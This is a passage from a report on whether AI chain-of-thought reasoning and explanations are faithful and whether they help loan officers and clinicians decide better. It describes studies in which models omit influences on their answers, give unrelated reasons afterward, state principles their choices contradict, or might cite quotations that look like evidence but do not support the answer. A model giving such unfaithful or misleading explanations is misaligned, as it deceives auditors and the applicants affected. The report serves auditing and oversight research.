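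The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. That figure probably understates the model's faithfulness. The published statistics imply roughly 350 changed decisions, about 220 in favour of the applicant with the religious sentence and 130 against. If the 130 were random variation, a similar number in the other direction probably were too, and in those cases the model was right not to cite religion. There is strong evidence of an overall effect, but it doesn't show which applicants were affected.

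### Editing the reasoning

Another test is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. How much it depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks and also with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family. One possible reason is that the largest models could answer many of the questions without written reasoning.

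Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time from the responses of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Kimi-K2.5 depended on written reasoning in mathematics, getting 96% of problems right with it and 2% without it, yet deleting any one step changed only about 1% of its answers.

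Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it does not improve accuracy and its individual steps do not matter. The deletion test alone cannot establish this. If an applicant has both heavy debts and missed payments, either may be enough for a refusal, so deleting one reason may not change the answer even if the model used both. The model can also work out the deleted step again from the application, which is still in its input.

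The highest scores in the study are also doubtful. On a task where the answer is either positive or negative, deleting one sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time. When the model received only one of its sentences, it returned to its original answer 1.6% of the time, although guessing would have matched it about half the time. Many of the edited runs probably produced no usable answer, which the test would have counted as a change.

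Adding a sentence to a model's reasoning gives clearer evidence that reasoning can affect an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an expected member, in this case Einstein, whom the models named more than 99% of the time. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a line, written as if by the model, saying that it must leave Einstein out because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected member appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models.

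The lender cannot check accuracy instead of running these tests. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how far each step in a model's reasoning on mathematics and multi-step questions depended on earlier text that did not logically support it. This kind of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

### Asking for reasons afterwards

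Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left Einstein out. The models gave the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases, or in 14% to 71% when it was the milder claim that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Otherwise they gave an unrelated reason, such as a preference for scientists who worked mainly in the twentieth century. These rates are somewhat too low because the researchers also asked the question when the list still included the expected person or item, so there was no omission to explain. The error is largest for DeepSeek-R1, because the inserted line changed its lists least often.

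Requested justifications do contain some information about a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The score is

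(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanation can draw on something about the model that an outsider cannot see.

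Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, on principle, it doesn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although a careful reader would have predicted from that principle that it would continue.

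The officer can test a justification herself if it makes a specific prediction. She could ask the model for a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, and then run the changed application. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this check and counts an explanation as faithful if the change reverses the model's answer. If the explanation is that an income of $60,000 would have been enough, but the model still refuses the applicant at $60,000, she should disregard the explanation. If the model approves the applicant, she has found a change that alters the decision, though perhaps not the main reason for it.

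### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model that reads "a professor thinks the answer is C" can choose C without writing anything down. If it has to combine several hints in a long calculation, it may need to write out the steps. METR tested whether software could detect from a model's written reasoning that the model had used a hint to answer a question it could not otherwise have answered. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) reports that when the model needed a chain of thought to use the hint, the chain almost always contained enough information to show that it had used the hint. This suggests that the hint tests find so many omissions because models can use their hints without writing out any steps.

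*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers another defence: reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. For example, a model may weigh twelve facts about an applicant and mention only three, all of which affected its decision. This is a fair correction to the claim that such reasoning is fabricated, but it is little help to an auditor if one of the nine omitted facts decided the case.

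METR's result is reassuring for tasks such as tracing payments through two years of bank statements, where the model probably cannot reach the answer without intermediate steps. It is less helpful for a typical loan decision, which a model can make from a few figures. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how an unmentioned fact can tip the choices a model makes along the way, while every step still sounds plausible. The essay argues that such nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but could not support complex scheming, because a model has to write out a complicated plan. In a loan file, a nudge could tip the judgement of whether a gap in employment is serious, and that one biased judgement would be enough to harm the applicant.

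### What a mention or an omission tells an auditor

If the original chain of thought mentions a factor, the auditor can conclude that the model had that information and wrote about it before answering. If it gives an applicant's religion as grounds for refusal, the auditor has good reason to investigate, whatever justification the applicant received. But she cannot conclude from the text alone that religion changed the result. To test that, she has to remove the applicant's religion from the file and rerun the decision several times.

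How much an auditor can learn from a factor's absence from a model's stated reasoning depends on how often the model cites factors of that kind when they influence its answers. Suppose that a manager's note influenced 20 of 100 refusals, and that the model never cites the note when the note had no influence. If the model cites such influences 70% of the time, it cites the note in 14 refusals, and the note influenced 6 of the other 86, or 7%. If it cites them only 10% of the time, it cites the note in 2 refusals, and the note influenced 18 of the other 98, or 18%. In the second case, the omission barely lowers the auditor's initial estimate of 20%.

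Leaving a factor out of the reasoning is stronger evidence that the model did not use it when using it would have required written work. If nothing in the reasoning resembles a calculation of the applicant's spending over two years, the model probably did not make one. This does not apply to a summary or a requested justification, since either may omit a factor that was in the original reasoning. The lender should therefore ask suppliers for the original text where they will provide it, and record in the log which kind of text it holds.

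## How people respond to explanations

An explanation, faithful or not, is useful to a loan officer only if it helps her tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In most experiments, explanations have not helped people do this, and they have often made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave online workers three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by a researcher. For logic questions, it was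 an argument of one or two sentences.

On all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score did better than either the AI or people working alone. Adding explanations had no measurable benefit. Accuracy on beer reviews was 89% with confidence scores alone and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

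In earlier studies that found explanations improve decisions, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, so people could raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often. In one study, people working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

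They also tried giving the argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases but were no more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer.

### Three accounts of the effect

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general view of how good the AI is, which improves simply because explanations are present.

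*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. On harder tasks, people used the explanations and overrelied less than when they saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when a larger bonus was at stake. Overreliance is therefore partly a choice, and an officer who spends forty seconds on a file and gains nothing by catching errors may reasonably skip even a good explanation.

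*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. For example, if the lender's model reads a monthly income of $4,000 from a payslip and highlights the line, the officer can check the figure in seconds. If the model instead estimates a 14% risk of default and cites high debts, she can confirm that the debts are high but not that they raise the risk by as much as the model assumes.

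These accounts can all be true. Ease of verification determines whether checking would work, effort influences whether people try it, and people who don't check rely on the impression of competence.

Fok also distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. If a model is right 90% of the time on cases that an officer gets right 70% of the time, following the model is a good strategy even when it turns out to be wrong. Most of these experiments measure reliance by outcome, so they count some sensible decisions as overreliance.

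### Making people think first

If people skip explanations to save effort, a designer can make skipping harder. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure.

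The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
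| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first reduced overreliance, but participants still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so participants must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. A lender would accept that trade-off only if missing an AI error costs it more than rejecting a correct recommendation. The experiment found no significant differences between the three techniques, so it gives no reason to prefer a thirty-second wait to having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

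Participants rated the systems that made them think as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They gave these systems slightly lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though chance could explain both differences. Individual participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A lender that chooses a display by asking officers which one they prefer may therefore pick the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

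People who enjoy mental effort may also benefit more from thinking first. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, thinking first raised their accuracy from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Other people's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so the difference appeared only in the harder part of the task.

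### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced a specialised network.

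| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made students more confident but no more accurate. In the 206 cases where a student had at first disagreed with the AI, 103 answers were right before the explanation and 100 after it, as calculated from the published percentages. The explanation had little room to help, since students had already reconsidered once. But in a second experiment, in which 100 students each solved ten difficult puzzles, showing the explanation together with the AI's answer did not detectably improve accuracy over showing the answer alone.

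Making explanations more persuasive does not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or an adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

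Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, while the increases with the two persuasive styles were not significant. An unplanned analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

Fok's account would predict this lack of benefit. Participants could already see that a student had studied five to ten hours a week and missed two classes. A paragraph about why such a student should pass gave them nothing new to check, and they could not look up whether the student had passed.

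### An exception on logic questions

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment had the opposite result. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of them right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
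| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot establish that students and the AI did better together than either would have alone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit logic questions because both are in words, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. In Fok's terms, a student can check each step of the argument against the passage in the question and notice one that doesn't follow.

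That does not explain why the expert explanations helped less. They came from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which a researcher wrote a short, plausible argument for every wrong option. ChatGPT-5's reasons for its wrong answers may have had more obvious flaws, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this. The result also comes from 20 students per group and only four wrong answers, and the experiments with puzzles used different models, so the type of task may not explain the contrast.

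### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how people respond to cited sources. They gave 308 people yes-or-no style questions that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. An AI answered each question and was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

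The first two columns of the table give the share of people who answered correctly. The last two combine those shares, first for an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and then for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to each answer in the same way.

| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | AI right in 50% of cases | AI right in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
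| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a lender would want. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit on wrong answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people given both would still score best because agreeing would usually be correct, though they could score 90% by always agreeing.

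People opened a source in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had not, and 19.5% if there were no sources to open. On these figures, slightly more than half of the improvement came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a source. However, careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not fully explain the higher accuracy.

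The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but citations in commercial tools often don't support the claims they accompany. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, though they still accepted most of them. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, and those questions may simply have been easier. If the effect is real,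 a supplier that makes its model's explanations more coherent without making its answers more accurate would remove a useful warning.

### Evidence on the same screen

People are more willing to check evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Two documents the AI had relied on were on the same screen, hidden until the participant clicked to open them. Participants had up to five minutes for each of eight claims. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

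One group also read an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The researchers expected the explanation of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
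|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Ordinary explanation | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. In one case, the AI rejected, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Its explanation listed a sentence from a document as a reason for more certainty, then listed part of the same sentence as a reason for less. Explanations of uncertainty may work better if they are written more clearly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. The windmill example illustrates the distinction, since an explanation can list influences faithfully and still leave a reader unsure what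 to do.

Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions. Participants who had explanations read less of the evidence. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it could if an explanation misrepresented a document that the reader then didn't open.

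In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues observed 23 experienced quiz players in a trivia tournament with AI teammates. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs and decided whether to change their own. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players answered nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Anyone who knows that boron and fluorine have atomic numbers 5 and 9 can find the mistake, because the midpoint is 7. The players kept nitrogen, which was correct.

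Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They did not assign explanations at random, so better AIs may have cited more clues and also given better answers. Teams gave an explanation as their reason for 4.4% of revised answers, and agreement between AIs for 54.8%.

The tournament also suggests how explanations could mislead people. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations. Good predictors of whether the AI was right included how well the explanation reflected the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The players responded more to surface features, such as quotations and words that matched the question. Only one feature, the use of evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both accuracy and trust. A model could learn to include quotations that look like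 evidence but don't support its answer, so a quotation helps only if the reader checks it.

### Warnings about bias

Some explanations describe an AI's general weaknesses rather than its individual answers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. The researchers gave each criminal history to invented men and women of two ethnic groups, so that any difference in treatment would come from the participants. Each participant made decisions without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

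People showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. Most of this benefit probably came from the recommendations, because fairness was only marginally better than with the same kind of balanced recommendations without charts. The bias figures in the charts were random numbers that contained no information about a real model, so any effect they had must have come from reminding people to think about bias. A fixed notice might work just as well. Such a reminder could make a loan officer more careful in general, but it would not help her find the biased recommendations.

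### Which explanations help

In these experiments, explanations were most likely to help when they let a person check the answer against something independent of the AI with less effort than redoing the task. People could easily find Bansal and colleagues' highlighted words in the reviews, but the highlights did not help. Judging a review took only about 17 seconds, so the highlights could not save much effort. Of the people who mentioned using explanations, 17% used them to check the AI's reasoning on reviews and only 2% on logic questions, where checking is harder.

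There is suggestive evidence that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Kim and colleagues have the strongest result because they assigned sources at random, but participants chose whether to open those sources. Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied the effort of checking and found, as expected, less overreliance when checking was easier. None of the other experiments changed how easy an answer was to check while keeping the length, fluency and content of the explanation the same. The cases where explanations helped also mostly involved trivia, factual claims and logic puzzles, which have answers that someone can look up or work out, so the inference is much weaker for predictions about the future.

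A lender can help a loan officer check the parts of a decision that have an answer in the file. The screen could show the relevant line of the payslip next to the income figure the model took from it, and the relevant clause of the credit policy next to the rule the model applied. For the most important figures, the officer could enter her own reading before she sees the model's. The log should record whether she opened the document, so that an auditor can tell whether she checked it or just clicked through. No explanation can let her verify a predicted default risk of, say, 14% against the file, because the file does not contain the answer. For that number, the lender has to rely on how well earlier scores matched whether borrowers later defaulted.

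## Whether people decide better with AI advice: pooled results and professional practice

Most single experiments on AI advice are small and use tasks unlike lending. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, estimated average effects by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

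### Hedges' g

Some of these experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each into Hedges' g:

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of people with the AI, M₂ is the baseline's average score, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

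A loan officer might get 70 of 100 cases right alone and 76 with help from an AI that would get 80 right by itself. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the samples are large, the effect size g for the officer with AI help is 0.6 compared with the officer alone and −0.4 compared with the AI alone. The pooled results follow the same pattern. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a gain that Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy.

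A lender cannot tell from these numbers how many more loan decisions would be correct, because g depends on how much officers' scores vary. If the scores had a standard deviation of 5, the same six-point gain would give a g of 1.2. The figure of 0.64 may also be too high, because gains over people alone were larger in small experiments, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy. Results also varied widely around the averages. People with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks.

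### Who is stronger alone

Whether a pair achieved synergy depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with.

| Stronger alone | Number of results | g against people alone | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* illustrates the reversal with two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds in photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Thomas Malone, a co-author of the meta-analysis, suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. A rough calculation supports this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, someone who always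 knew which of the two to trust would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People working with the AI fell 5 points short of that limit on the birds and 19 points short on the reviews.

Part of the reversal comes from the change of baseline. When the person is stronger, both columns of the table show the same comparison, and the two figures differ only because of how the statistical model estimates them. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 results separately, both figures were 0.39. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A little good advice is enough for synergy if that person starts ahead of the AI, but a person who starts behind has to catch up first. The AI in fact helped people more when it was the stronger partner.

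Results also varied with the type of task. Synergy was negative for decisions (g = −0.27) and positive for creating content such as text or images (0.19), although the positive result could be due to chance. It was lower still for yes-or-no decisions (−0.53). This is discouraging for decisions such as whether to approve a loan, but these groups of experiments differ in many other ways.

### Explanations and feedback

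Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed synergy. The average g was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. For confidence scores, it was −0.12 with them and −0.29 without. These comparisons are mostly between different experiments with different tasks, so they could miss a modest benefit.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw only an AI's prediction and people in the same experiment who also saw an explanation. The pooled effect of adding an explanation was 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), which is indistinguishable from zero. This estimate includes confidence scores, which they counted as a kind of explanation.

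People who saw AI predictions with explanations did much better than people who had no AI, by 0.59. A supplier that quoted only this figure would credit the explanations with a benefit that probably came from the predictions.

Some explanations can be useful even when the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers one reason for the spread. It re-analysed two earlier experiments and estimated how much an ideal decision-maker could have gained from the explanations. When people judged whether reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond people's own answers, so even perfect use of them would have changed little. When people tried to detect deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation improved their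 decisions. The lender could run a similar check before buying an explanation tool, by recording officers' unaided decisions on old files and testing whether adding the explanations improves predictions of the outcomes.

Another possibility is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included feedback.

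| Results | g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since an officer who never finds out which explanations accompanied wrong answers cannot learn the warning signs. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that participants gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

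The evidence is too weak to justify the word "only". No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues found the same direction of results after adjusting for other study characteristics, but this cannot rule out differences nobody recorded. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. It is also unclear why Berger and colleagues list 172 results with explanations when Vaccaro and colleagues list 142, since the re-analysis used the original labels. An experiment that randomly assigned both explanations and feedback would settle more than another re-analysis of the same papers.

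### Clinicians with a biased AI

Most participants in this research have little at stake and no training in the task. Several trials have tested AI advice with doctors, who have training and experience.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI and three with predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

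| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Standard AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Predictions with explanations | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The explanations may have recovered about two of the points lost to the biased AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour accounts for the failure by saying that a clinician first has to understand what an explanation means. A hospital doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung cannot tell from the highlighting how the model interpreted it.

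The losses were much larger than the gains. On these figures, predictions would do more harm than good if the biased AI supplied more than about a fifth of them without explanations, or more than about a third with explanations. A lender whose model is biased against a small group of applicants might therefore find that its officers decide better overall but much worse about that group.

### Radiologists with AI probabilities

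In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They compared the assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's and the AI's judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

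The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did make the radiologists more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

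log(posterior odds) = b · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d · log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction favours the condition being present. A radiologist who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b below 1). But they also treated its prediction as independent of their own judgement, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

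Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on a scan leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 40% chance that the patient has it. If the AI's estimate is based only on the shadow, hers should stay at 40%. If she treats its prediction as fresh evidence, she counts the shadow twice. She applies a likelihood ratio of (0.4/0.6) / (0.1/0.9) = 6, and her estimate rises to 80%. Even if she gives the prediction half that weight, her estimate rises to 62%.

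Agarwal and colleagues show that giving an AI too little weight would never by itself make decisions worse than having no AI, but double counting the same evidence can. This matters for lending because the officer and the model usually use the same file. If a gap in employment has already worried the officer and also raises the model's risk score, the high score is weaker confirmation than it appears. Telling officers to trust the model more could make this worse, since they would give more weight to evidence they have already counted. Showing officers which documents the model used might help, but this experiment did not test that.

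Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists actually use AI advice, most cases are best sent to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with their own judgment, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with AI help.

### Explanations for specialists

Explanations clearly helped in another trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

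| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw one diagnosis. But the last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

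The advice itself was also better. GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, a difference of five percentage points. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But in cases where all three outputs were right or all were wrong, it had no significant advantage, and the list of five diagnoses did slightly better. Reasoning before answering may have helped mainly by making GPT-4 more accurate. If so, a lender could get much of the benefit without showing the reasoning to anyone.

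Specialists gained little from image explanations in a smaller study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively, and the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, about 16% of those covered, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

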